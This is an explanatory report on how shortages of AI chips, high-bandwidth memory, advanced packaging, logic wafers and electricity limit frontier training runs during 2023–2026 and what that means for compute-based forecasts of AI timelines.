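# Chip supply and AI timelines: how hardware shortages limit training runs, and what forecasts assumed

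## What does chip supply have to do with when advanced AI arrives?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, such as doing most office jobs as well as a skilled person. Many timelines rest on the observation that developers keep training new models with several times more computing power ("compute") than the last ones, and the new models keep getting better. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

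That growth in training compute depends on the supply of specialised processors, usually called AI accelerators or AI chips. A few companies make nearly all of them and need years to add capacity. If they cannot keep up, the models of 2028 or 2029 will get less compute than a straight extrapolation predicts, and forecasts based on that extrapolation probably give too early a date. Forecasters disagree about how much too early, because some think better algorithms can make up for a shortage of chips and others think finding better algorithms takes chips too.

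The usual case for putting compute at the centre is historical, and Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* sets it out. Training AlphaGo Zero or GPT-4 would have been prohibitively expensive in 1980. Researchers who expected general AI to come from the right theory of intelligence found, over and over, that simple methods began to work once computing got cheap enough. Training data could also run short, but a developer who divides a compute budget well between a bigger model and more data needs the data to grow only about half as fast as the compute. (That compares growth rates. It does not settle how much usable data there is.)

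### Counting a training run

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and training compute is the total FLOP a developer uses to train one model, while FLOP/s measures a chip's speed in operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with Nvidia's A100 chip, which has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s and would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP if it ran at that speed for a week.

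For a whole run, Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives the identity on which everything later depends:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of that speed achieved × duration

Take 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Suppose the developer achieves 40% of that speed and trains for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds:

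100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so this run is about 17 times larger. The first model Epoch AI estimates at over 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025.

The 40% is the share of their datasheet peak speed that chips reach in training. They fall short of the peak because data arrives from memory more slowly than the processor could use it, thousands of chips have to exchange results over a network, and some of the work does not split evenly between them. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30–50% as typical for large runs.

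Developers can also calculate the same total from the size of the model and the amount of training data. For a standard language model, training compute is roughly 6 × the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) × the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. With 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer can train a model of one trillion parameters on about 58 trillion tokens. With half the chips and the same speed, utilisation and duration, the developer would have to halve the parameters, halve the tokens, or reduce both by a smaller amount.

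Developers use many kinds of chip, so analysts count capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts other chips to H100e by comparing peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100e. (The 10¹⁵ FLOP/s above is the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic, and the chip is about twice as fast at 8 bits.) The unit is a bit crude because it leaves out memory and networking. Epoch AI found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when 8-bit capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

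### From chips to a date

A compute-based forecast starts from chip supply. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, the hardware supplement to a widely read scenario, projects that the world's AI computing capacity will grow 2.25× a year and the leading company's share of it 1.5× a year, so the leading company's capacity would grow about 3.4× a year. The projection would fail if chip production grew more slowly than expected or if the leading company could not keep increasing its share.

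Better algorithms get more out of each FLOP, and effective compute accounts for this by multiplying training compute by the gain from algorithms. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) used an early version of the idea, based on how much compute the training methods of 2012 would have needed to match the models of 2018. It estimated that effective compute for the largest experiments grew 7.5 million-fold over those six years, with a 300,000-fold increase in raw compute multiplied by a 25-fold gain from algorithms. For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved roughly every eight months, a gain of about 2.8× a year.

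If training compute grows 5× a year and algorithms improve 2.8× a year, effective compute grows about 14× a year, and a thousandfold gain takes 2.6 years. If a hardware slowdown cut growth in training compute to 2.5× a year, the same gain would take 3.5 years. That is well short of double the time, because the calculation assumes algorithms keep improving at the same rate. It is less clear whether they would during a chip shortage, since researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments on chips.

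The last step maps effective compute to capability, and forecasters have to assume the form of this relationship because nobody knows it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, write it as Y = F(AC), where effective compute (AC) is training compute C times an algorithmic multiplier A. Y is the time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human time) that a model completes at a stated success rate. They argue from the historical record that F is a power law, which means that every tenfold rise in effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. As a check, they examined two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which the algorithms stay the same and only the compute varies. A single slope accounted for about 91% of the variation, after allowing each family and benchmark its own starting level. However, the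 line flattened somewhat at the top, and they do not treat the result as decisive.

A forecast can be right about chip supply and still be wrong about when advanced AI arrives. Some researchers doubt that a smooth curve can relate compute to capabilities, because some abilities seem to appear suddenly at a certain scale. Epoch AI is more optimistic, at least over short periods, arguing that averages over many tasks rise smoothly even where single tasks jump. Firms with much less compute also sometimes come close to the leaders. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek did so on some benchmarks with a fraction of OpenAI's training compute. According to Heim and Koessler, improvements that developers make after the main training run can be worth as much as a 5× to 20× increase in training compute, which is one to two years of hardware growth at the recent pace.

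### What has to exist before a run can start

A company such as Nvidia, Google or Amazon designs a chip. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, then makes logic wafers. These are silicon discs that it cuts into dies, the parts that do the arithmetic. To make the wafers, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands builds.

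A die also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked memory that sits beside the processor so that data reaches it fast enough. Most HBM comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. These companies ship it to TSMC, which joins dies and memory into a working chip by a process called CoWoS, the dominant form of advanced packaging. Packaging can't begin until the memory arrives, so finished dies sit unused without HBM. In Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its component estimates, a typical chip's logic wafer is complete about ten weeks before the chip is sold, and the chip enters packaging about eight weeks before the sale.

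The chips also need servers, networking and cooling equipment, a building, and electricity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. With the overheads that Epoch AI uses for servers and cooling, the 100,000 chips in the example need about 140 megawatts for the whole 100 days.

These steps have very different lead times, meaning the time between deciding to add capacity and being able to use it. Making another batch of chips on existing production lines takes months. Building a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years, according to Epoch AI's figures. A new chip factory takes two to four years, and sometimes longer, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Because a chip needs all of its inputs, output grows only as fast as the slowest step allows, and that step's capacity this year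 depends largely on what companies chose to build there some years ago.

### Stock, output, constraint and shock

The compute stock is the total capacity of AI chips installed at a given time, while chip output is the new capacity that manufacturers produce and sell in a given period. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's capacity at around 20 million H100e in May 2026. Output, which Epoch AI measures by the capacity of chips sold each quarter, has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. Cumulative sales are the usual proxy for the stock, but an imperfect one, because Epoch AI counts chips on delivery, before they are switched on, and does not subtract retired chips.

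Training runs draw on the stock of existing chips, while factory trouble reduces the output of new ones. When the stock grows 2.5× a year, chips from the past twelve months make up roughly 60% of it. If output held at its current rate, the stock would still grow by about 90% in the following year, compared with 150% if output had kept growing, and by a bit under 50% in the year after that. If output stopped altogether, the stock would stop growing but would not shrink.

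A supply constraint is a lasting limit on how fast chips, memory or power can be expanded, such as the tightness in wafers and memory during 2026. A supply shock is a sudden, unexpected loss of chips, memory or power, such as an earthquake that closed TSMC's factories or, for the country it targets, an unexpected export ban. A constraint slows growth for years, so it delays distant milestones more than near ones. After a shock, growth may resume at its old rate from a lower level, which would delay all later milestones by a similar amount. A forecaster who has already assumed that factories will be built slowly has no reason to change a date when they are.

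### Why the training run shrinks last

A chip shortage raises prices first. The cost of renting a given chip normally falls as better ones arrive, but CNAS found that the rental price of an H100, a 2023 chip, was higher in 2026 than several years earlier. This directly affects OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of the compute they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026). Some prices for ordinary memory also rose more than 600% in 2025. A well-funded laboratory can pay these prices and carry on with its plans, so for a while the shortage visibly affects only its budget.

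Higher prices also move supply from one buyer to another. Phone makers have historically used far more advanced wafer capacity than AI chips have, and AI companies expanded by outbidding them. Analysts cited by CNAS expected the shortage and price of memory to shrink the PC market by 11% and the smartphone market by 13% in 2026. But Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers already took over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply (by value) in 2025, so any further supply they win would have to come mostly from each other. In March 2026, Nvidia also moved TSMC capacity between its own products, from the H200, whose sales to China had stalled, to its next generation, Vera Rubin, for which American firms had confirmed orders.

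Reallocating chip capacity can badly hurt the customers who lose it, as carmakers found during the pandemic. They cancelled chip orders because they expected a slump, and chip manufacturers gave the capacity to other customers. When demand for cars came back, unfinished cars sat on factory lots because they lacked parts worth a few dollars. The estimated cost in 2021 was $210 billion, even though the chip factories were still running.

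A developer short of chips can also train for longer, since training compute is the number of chips multiplied by the effective speed of each chip and the length of the run. With 50,000 H100s instead of 100,000, a developer can still reach 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by training for 200 days instead of 100. The shortage then doesn't shrink the run, but it delays the model by more than three months.

A laboratory can also reallocate its own chips. It can tighten usage limits on customers, as Anthropic did at peak hours, or cut back on experiments, and keep the final training run (the one that produces the released model) at full size. The example run needs 100,000 H100e, only 0.5% of a world stock of 20 million, so it could go ahead in almost any shortage. Later runs could be harder to supply. If training compute keeps growing 5× a year with no help from faster arithmetic, better utilisation or longer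 runs, the equivalent run needs 500,000 H100e a year later and 2.5 million the year after that, which is more than the 1.5 million in the largest data centre that Epoch AI knew of in November 2026.

A smaller training run is also only weak evidence of a chip shortage. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI attributes to market pressure to release a model sooner. Meanwhile, OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

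## Which parts of the chip supply chain have run short, and when?

AI chips have been hard to get for most of the time since 2023, though the scarce component has changed. Advanced packaging limited output until early 2025, when high-bandwidth memory became the main constraint. During 2026 TSMC also ran short of logic wafers, and packaging became tight again. Components have different lead times, so the length of a shortage depends partly on which one is scarce.

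### Packaging, 2023 to early 2025

In CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) packaging, TSMC sets the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on a silicon interposer, a thin layer of wiring that joins them through short, dense connections. It then mounts the result on a substrate, which connects it to a circuit board. Conventional packaging can't fit enough connections for a modern AI chip, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

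TSMC does this packaging on 12-inch wafers. A larger chip with more memory around it takes up more of each wafer, so the same production line finishes fewer chips a month. When a package fails, TSMC also has to throw away the die and the memory inside it. Failures were a particular problem with CoWoS-L, the version Nvidia needed for its Blackwell chips, until a manufacturing change lowered the failure rate in late 2024.

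In 2023, when developers were competing for H100s, TSMC had little of this capacity. Epoch AI, relying on trade reports because TSMC publishes no figures, puts it at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of that year, about a fifth of the level two years later. Epoch AI's estimates of who used the capacity only begin in 2024, so they can't confirm that packaging was the limit in 2023, but it probably was. Ordinary memory was certainly plentiful: TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*, a semiconductor newsletter, puts memory inventories at 31 weeks in the first quarter of 2023. (HBM could still have been tight, since ordinary memory can't replace it.)

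TSMC more than doubled its packaging capacity in 2024, to 35,000–40,000 wafers a month, and nearly doubled it again in 2025, to 65,000–75,000. For a while, this was still not enough. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, the four leading American AI chip designers, used an estimated 98% of the capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the next quarter. Their share fell to 83% in the second quarter of 2025 as TSMC added capacity. According to industry reports, inventories of the older version, CoWoS-S, built up in mid-2025 while the supply of CoWoS-L stayed tight, so Nvidia may still have been short of packaging even if there was some slack overall.

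### Memory, from 2025

An HBM stack is several chips of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, layered and wired together vertically. Designers have been putting more HBM into each new AI chip. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes, while its B300 has 288, or 3.6 times as much. The B300 made up 63% of the AI chips Nvidia sold in late 2025.

Memory tightened while packaging eased, as Epoch AI's estimates of the four designers' combined share show:

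| Quarter | Share of CoWoS capacity | Share of HBM supply, by value |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| Q1 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Q4 2025 | 84% | 97% |

Part of the jump in early 2025 came from American export controls, which removed most Chinese buyers from the HBM market. The world HBM market roughly doubled in value, from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025. Nvidia gained the most, as its HBM consumption nearly tripled over the same period, from about $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion.

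The four designers' spending on chip components rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component cost rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. The share almost certainly rose, but the size of the rise is less clear. If only the cost of memory is uncertain, the plausible ranges are 48–56% and 60–67%, which don't overlap. If every component's cost is off in the least favourable direction, the ranges widen to 42–62% and 54–73% and overlap.

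Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make more than 90% of the world's DRAM, according to *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. A new memory factory costs $15–20 billion and usually takes several years to start production. The companies can make more high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sooner by moving wafer capacity from ordinary DRAM. They have done so on a large scale, and *HBM Capacity Cannibalization* (2026), from the research consultancy Aranca, reports that supply of both has tightened as a result. CSIS cites a projection that data centres will take about 70% of the world's memory output in 2026.

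This is why an AI shortage raised the price of memory for phones and PCs. It also makes memory prices hard to interpret. TechInsights notes that the average selling price of DRAM, including HBM, rose fastest in 2024 and more slowly afterwards, while the spot price (the price for immediate delivery) began to soar. The average therefore hides much of the increase faced by buyers without long-term contracts.

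### How Epoch AI made the estimates

Chip designers don't publish how much packaging or memory they use, so Epoch AI infers it from sales of finished chips. It starts with estimated sales, adds chips that companies had made but not yet sold, and moves the components back to the quarter in which the factories would have used them. Then it multiplies the number of chips by what each type needs. For packaging, the calculation is:

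CoWoS wafers used = chips produced ÷ (packages per wafer × share of packages that work)

For memory, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the gigabytes in each and the price per gigabyte, again allowing for failed packages. It divides each result by an estimate of total supply to get the four designers' share.

Epoch AI also has to estimate total supply. For logic wafers, it uses TSMC's revenue. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned about $8 billion from wafers made with its 3 nm process ("3 nm" names a manufacturing generation, and smaller numbers are newer). At an assumed $20,000 per wafer, that is 400,000 wafers, or about 445,000 worldwide if TSMC makes 90% of them. For packaging, Epoch AI draws a straight line between the year-end capacity figures. For HBM, it relies on Micron's statements about market size and analysts' estimates of each supplier's share.

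Other analysts get similar results. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated 385,000 TSMC wafers at 3 nm for the same quarter. TrendForce put Nvidia's share of HBM in 2025 at 68%, against Epoch AI's 69%. The largest disagreement is over Google, whose chips Broadcom helps produce. JP Morgan estimated 96,000 packaging wafers for Broadcom in 2025, while Epoch AI estimated 81,000 for Google. JP Morgan's figure may include chips for other companies.

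The annual figures are more reliable than the quarterly ones. Epoch AI warns that two estimates in the table are especially sensitive to assumptions about timing and inventory: the 99% for packaging in the first quarter of 2025 and the 97% for memory in the last quarter. We also can't infer from a share close to 100% how many more chips the designers would have bought if they could. The fact that SK Hynix and Micron had sold out for the year is better evidence of unmet demand.

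### Why logic wafers were easier to get

In 2025 the four designers used only 10–12% of the world's advanced logic wafers, far below their share of CoWoS capacity or HBM. (The exact figures depend on the calculation. Epoch AI gives about 12% for logic in one analysis and 10% in another that assumes different manufacturing delays. The second also puts packaging at 87% instead of over 90%.)

To make twice as many chips that year, the four would have needed TSMC to build more packaging capacity, because other customers had hardly any for them to take. They would also have needed about another tenth of the world's logic supply, which they could have won by outbidding other buyers, as they had before. Epoch AI calls logic a "softer constraint" for this reason. TSMC's advanced lines were already busy, though, so other customers would have received fewer wafers.

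The move to newer chips makes this harder. Most AI chips sold in 2025 used the 5 nm generation, which includes a variant TSMC sells as 4 nm. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, uses 3 nm, where Apple alone probably buys more wafers than all four AI designers together. By Epoch AI's figures, about 37% of the advanced wafers produced worldwide in 2025 were 3 nm. If the four designers had bought the same number of wafers entirely at 3 nm, they would have needed about 27% of the 3 nm supply, compared with 10% of the supply of all advanced wafers.

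TSMC's capacity has also grown much more slowly than AI chip output. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), an analyst recalled a company chart in which 3 nm and 5 nm capacity grew about 25% a year from 2022 to 2027. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, replied that the figure was now higher but did not give it. AI chip output could grow 2.5-fold a year only because designers took a larger share of the wafers and got more computing out of each one. Their share can't keep growing forever. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips and other processors, already brought in 66% of TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 22% for smartphones.

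### Wafers and packaging in 2026

By January 2026, TSMC's managers were saying that the main limit on AI was their own wafer supply rather than electricity, according to the summary in StatementDog's transcript of the company's results call, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. Early that year, TSMC refused requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more production, according to a report in The Information cited in Maruccia's *TSMC struggles to meet surging AI chip demand amid data center boom*. TSMC was preparing additional lines in Japan and Arizona, but none would start before 2027.

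Refusals like these result partly from how TSMC sets prices. Wei said on the July call that TSMC would not suddenly charge four or five times as much, because its customers could not survive it. If TSMC won't let prices rise until demand falls to match supply, it has to decide who gets the wafers. Memory makers have let prices rise much further. Wei said he was jealous of a memory company with a gross margin of 86%, when TSMC's was about 68%.

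Nobody outside TSMC knows how large the gap is. Maruccia reports that Wei told investors the most advanced lines could meet only a third of demand, which would put demand 200% above supply. On the July call, an analyst said most listeners assumed a gap of 30–50% and asked whether it was larger. Wei said only that it was very big. He also said that every customer tells him the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth", seemingly because orders exaggerate demand during a shortage. Customers who expect to get less than they ask for have a reason to ask for more.

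Packaging also ran short again. Analysts expected TSMC to reach 90,000–110,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2026, about 40% more than a year earlier, after much faster growth in 2024 and 2025. In July, Wei said packaging was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth, and he welcomed a competing technology from Intel. His account is fairly believable, since a supplier has little to gain from inventing a shortage that sends customers to a rival, although TSMC can sell more wafers if another company packages them. *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) reported the same month that Nvidia was still short of chips and that demand was spilling over to other factories and packaging firms.

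Less prominent parts also ran short. Wei said that chip testers were scarce because some customers' products needed more testing, and that TSMC was spending more on testers. Factories make power-management chips with old processes, but these were short too because AI data centres use so many. The evidence for substrate shortages is weaker. Fusion Worldwide's *Inside the AI Bottleneck* describes shortages of advanced substrates and of T-glass, the glass fibre that stiffens them. Fusion Worldwide distributes electronic parts and benefits when they are scarce, so its account needs confirmation from companies that buy them.

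TSMC's account of its difficulties changed over the year. In July its chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said he foresaw no bottlenecks in the company's expansion plans because it had prepared with its equipment suppliers well in advance. In December, Wei said at a ceremony for TSMC's fifth factory in Arizona that he had no more wafers to share. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, followed him on stage and asked for more anyway, according to Mint's *‘No more wafers’*. Wei blamed late equipment deliveries and joked that customers should talk to ASML, Applied Materials and Lam Research, according to the Taiwanese news channel SETN's *沒多餘晶圓了！魏哲家點名3大設備商高層「台積電晶圓不夠去找他們要」* (2026). A joke at a ceremony is weak evidence, but if the machines are late, TSMC can't solve the problem just by raising its budget.

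### When suppliers expect relief

TSMC has nearly 20 factories and packaging plants in development, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC's A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). Its second Arizona factory should begin volume production in the third quarter of 2027, and Wei expects 2 nm capacity to more than double that year. TSMC is also adding three factories for 3 nm, in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan, and converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm. It raised its 2026 investment budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, though Wei said part of the increase reflected higher tool prices, which add no capacity.

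Wei has not said when supply will catch up. In July he expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030, perhaps with a dip before then. He said it now takes five to seven years to develop a new process, build the capacity and reach high volume, so TSMC has to commit to much of its capacity long before it knows what customers will want. *The Chip Shortage Just Got a 2027 Date Stamp* (2026), from the investor newsletter Money Morning, reports that AMD's Su expected much more supply in 2027 but could use still more, and that AMD now plans three to five years ahead with its partners instead of one or two.

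Most forecasts of when the memory shortage will ease fall in 2027 or 2028. In May 2026, Epoch AI described all three HBM suppliers as effectively sold out and expected the bottleneck to last through 2027. Customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and lithography machines. According to CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, SK Hynix's planned factories are unlikely to bring relief before late 2027. Money Morning reports that Micron had already committed much of its 2027 output and that the shortage could get worse going into 2028. The market research firm IDC (2026) expects the shortage to continue beyond 2027 in some parts of the market. Hwang (2026), in *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 27*, expects a turning point in 2028, when new factories start up, but notes that some analysts predict a shortage until 2030.

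Many of the people who gave these dates profit from scarcity. A memory maker that persuades customers the shortage will last until 2028 can charge more today and sign longer contracts. Su has an interest too, since investors value AMD more highly if they believe it can sell everything it makes. Hwang and IDC have less at stake, but analysts get much of their information from the suppliers. Customers' offers to finance SK Hynix's factories are better evidence, if the reports are right, because the customers would be risking their own money on the shortage lasting.

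### Why suppliers don't build faster

A chip factory costs nearly as much to own when idle as when full, and it opens years after the company decides to build it. If demand has fallen by then, the owner still has to pay for it. This happened to memory makers in the glut of 2023. *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, says the industry remains wary of investing too much and causing another collapse. It also describes hoarding, which makes demand look stronger than it is. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, also identifies future overcapacity as a risk.

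Memory producers may be limiting supply for profit as well as out of caution. IDC attributes part of the memory shortage to "deliberate supply discipline", meaning that the big producers put profitability ahead of volume. Outsiders can't easily tell the two motives apart, because both lead a company to build less than its customers ask for. Either way, high prices may bring new capacity more slowly than a simple model of supply and demand would predict.

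TSMC faces a similar risk. Maruccia notes that its margins shrank and production lines sat idle after the pandemic boom in electronics, and that the same could happen if AI companies could no longer pay for their orders. Wei said in July that TSMC checks the progress of AI data centres, down to the buildings and racks, to make sure its chips won't end up in storage. By October it was sending staff to the United States to inspect construction sites and their power supply, according to ServerNews' *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США*, a Russian account of reporting by The Register. The article also cites a June report that builders had started work on only half of the American data centres due to open in 2026.

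Demand could also weaken if AI companies earn less than they planned. On 4 December 2026, the day Wei said he had no more wafers to share, shares in Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD each fell about 8%. The German investor page *TSMC Aktie* (2026) attributes the fall to a weak American job market and a report that OpenAI had missed its revenue targets.

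## Is electricity a tighter limit than chips?

Electricity was probably not a tighter limit than chips in 2026, at least for the American companies that train the largest models. Evidence from that year suggests they were short of chips more often than of power, though some of their data centres opened late. Analysts disagree about whether chips will still be the tighter limit in 2030.

Every chip in a training run draws electricity for months, and a site can run only as many chips as its power supply allows. Any extra chips a developer buys sit idle until more power arrives. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Dylan Patel says an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour over five years. Electricity accounts for only about 10 cents of that, so 100,000 idle H100s would cost their owner roughly $3 million a day.

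### How many chips a gigawatt can run

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that an installed H100 needs 1,700 watts at peak. Only 41% of that goes to the chip itself, and the rest to other server parts, networking, cooling and losses in distributing the power. The conversion is:

number of chips = site power ÷ power per chip, including overhead

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s, which needed about 27 megawatts (MW) at 1,700 W each. A gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 MW, would run about 590,000 H100s. Running at 40% of peak speed for 100 days, they would perform about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly 100 times the compute used to train GPT-4.

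The overhead varies by site. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by Epoch AI and EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, puts the peak power of xAI's first 100,000 H100s at about 150 MW. That is about 1,500 watts per chip, so a gigawatt would run about 670,000 of them.

Newer chips use more power each but do more computing per watt. According to EPRI, Nvidia's B200 draws 1,000 watts, compared with 700 for the H100, and performs 127% more operations per second, so it is about 60% more efficient. A gigawatt can therefore power fewer B200s than H100s, but the B200s do more computing in total.

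Recent additions show a similar gain. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, gained 255,000 H100e on 1 November 2026, using another 206 MW, or about 810 watts per H100e. This is IT power, which covers the computing hardware but not cooling. Adding 20–40% for the rest of the site, as Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) does by default, gives 970–1,130 watts. A gigawatt of total power would then run 880,000 to 1.03 million H100e, at least 50% more than with H100s.

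At a site with a fixed power supply, a developer can increase training compute by installing more efficient chips or by training for longer. EPRI uses this to estimate how fast the power needed for the largest runs grows. If training compute grows 4× a year, runs get 26% longer and hardware gets 40% more efficient, then:

growth in power = 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4) ≈ 2.3× a year

EPRI warns that these factors affect each other. A developer with more efficient chips may train a bigger model instead of using less electricity. A developer that can't lengthen its training runs may accept slower growth in compute instead of building a larger cluster.

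### What companies have built

The three largest sites that Epoch AI tracked in November 2026 were all close to a gigawatt of IT power:

| Site | IT power | Computing capacity | Planned IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 H100e | 1,925 MW (2028) |
| Colossus 2 (xAI) | 946 MW | 1.5 million H100e | 1,531 MW (2027) |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 H100e | 824 MW |

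Colossus 2 has nearly twice the computing capacity of New Carlisle on slightly less power, so a site's power alone is a poor guide to how large a model it can train. The estimates are also rough. Epoch AI says about 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. That is about 2.3× a year, just enough for training compute to grow fourfold a year under EPRI's formula. Fivefold growth would require 2.8× a year, unless runs get longer or chips get more efficient at a faster rate.

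OpenAI's data centre in Abilene can be checked against its published target, which EPRI reported in August 2025 as 1.2 GW by 2026. The 824 MW of IT power comes to about 1.15 GW with 40% added for cooling and losses, so the project roughly met its target for both size and date. But according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, OpenAI's whole Stargate programme had only 0.3 GW running in April 2026, out of more than 9 GW projected by 2029, so most of the sites that would test the power supply don't exist yet.

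A gigawatt site typically takes two years to build by Epoch AI's count, but GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that individual projects range from just over a year to about 3.6 years. Epoch AI counts from when satellite images or permits show that land clearing has begun until the site's total power reaches 1 GW. The figure therefore excludes any time the developer spent beforehand waiting for permits or a promise of electricity.

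It also leaves out projects that never reached construction, the ones a power shortage would be most likely to stop. *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), from SynMax, which sells satellite monitoring, has the same gap. It finds that build times have fallen by five months for projects that break ground. The June 2026 report that builders had started on only half of the American data centres due that year implies that many are delayed. Some may have lacked power, but others may have lacked money or tenants, or may never have been serious plans.

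### Waiting for the grid

A new power line takes longer to build than a chip factory. According to *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*, transmission projects take about a decade, and a typical solar, wind or battery project takes about five years, including permits and grid studies. The backlog for gas turbines stretches into the early 2030s. The utility AEP Ohio had so many requests that it paused all new data-centre connections.

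Energy Intelligence's *US Grid Constraints Dent Data Center Demand Outlook* also describes a turbine backlog of several years and problems with permits and labour. It quotes the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, as saying that utilities can't get enough power for data centres, though he had a reason to stress the shortage because he was arguing for looser constraints on energy projects. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026), a think tank, also cites political opposition and expects the limits to tighten, but notes that American projects still move faster than those in most other countries.

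CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. However, the paper assumes this and studies how to relieve the shortage, so it is weak evidence that electricity is scarcer than chips.

Epoch AI's researchers have moved away from the view that electricity is the tighter limit. In 2024, Epoch AI expected power to limit training first, followed by chip manufacturing. It then studied 500 AI supercomputers and found that their performance had doubled every nine months, with the number of chips and the performance of each chip both growing 1.6× a year, according to ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?*. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports that Epoch AI concluded companies would probably get the chips and capital they needed but might run into power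 constraints by 2030. In December 2025, though, Epoch AI published an essay arguing that power is less of a bottleneck than people think.

### Generating power on site

A developer can avoid much of the wait by generating electricity on its own side of the utility connection, or "behind the meter". xAI did this in Memphis when it doubled its first Colossus site to 200,000 chips, running gas generators while it waited for a 300 MW grid supply, according to EPRI. OpenAI's Stargate and Meta's Hyperion data centres also rely on gas turbines. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that gas is fairly cheap and available all day, and that gas plants are quick to build.

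Patel, whose firm SemiAnalysis tracks orders for generating equipment, expects about half of the capacity added towards the end of the decade to be behind the meter. Only three companies make the large turbines for combined-cycle plants, the most efficient kind of gas plant, but he counts 16 manufacturers of gas-powered generating equipment. Developers can use converted aircraft engines, ship engines, diesel-style piston engines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries. Nebius, a cloud company, is running ship engines for a Microsoft data centre in New Jersey.

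Many of these options are inefficient, but AI companies can afford them. Patel estimates that a combined-cycle plant costs about $1,500 per kilowatt and that alternatives could cost as much as $3,500. At 1.7 kilowatts per H100, the extra $2,000 per kilowatt adds $3,400 per chip, or about 8 cents an hour over five years. That is small compared with the $1.40 an hour the chip already costs, and it lets companies switch the chip on sooner.

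By the same arithmetic, a rise in fuel prices probably wouldn't stop many training runs. Patel estimates that if the price of electricity doubled, an H100 would cost $1.50 an hour instead of $1.40. A physical shortage of gas would be worse, because generators without fuel can't power the chips at any price. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* projects that the extra demand will require 10–20% more American gas production, and that new export terminals will add roughly as much demand again. According to the report, the country can technically supply both, and the main obstacles are institutional and regulatory.

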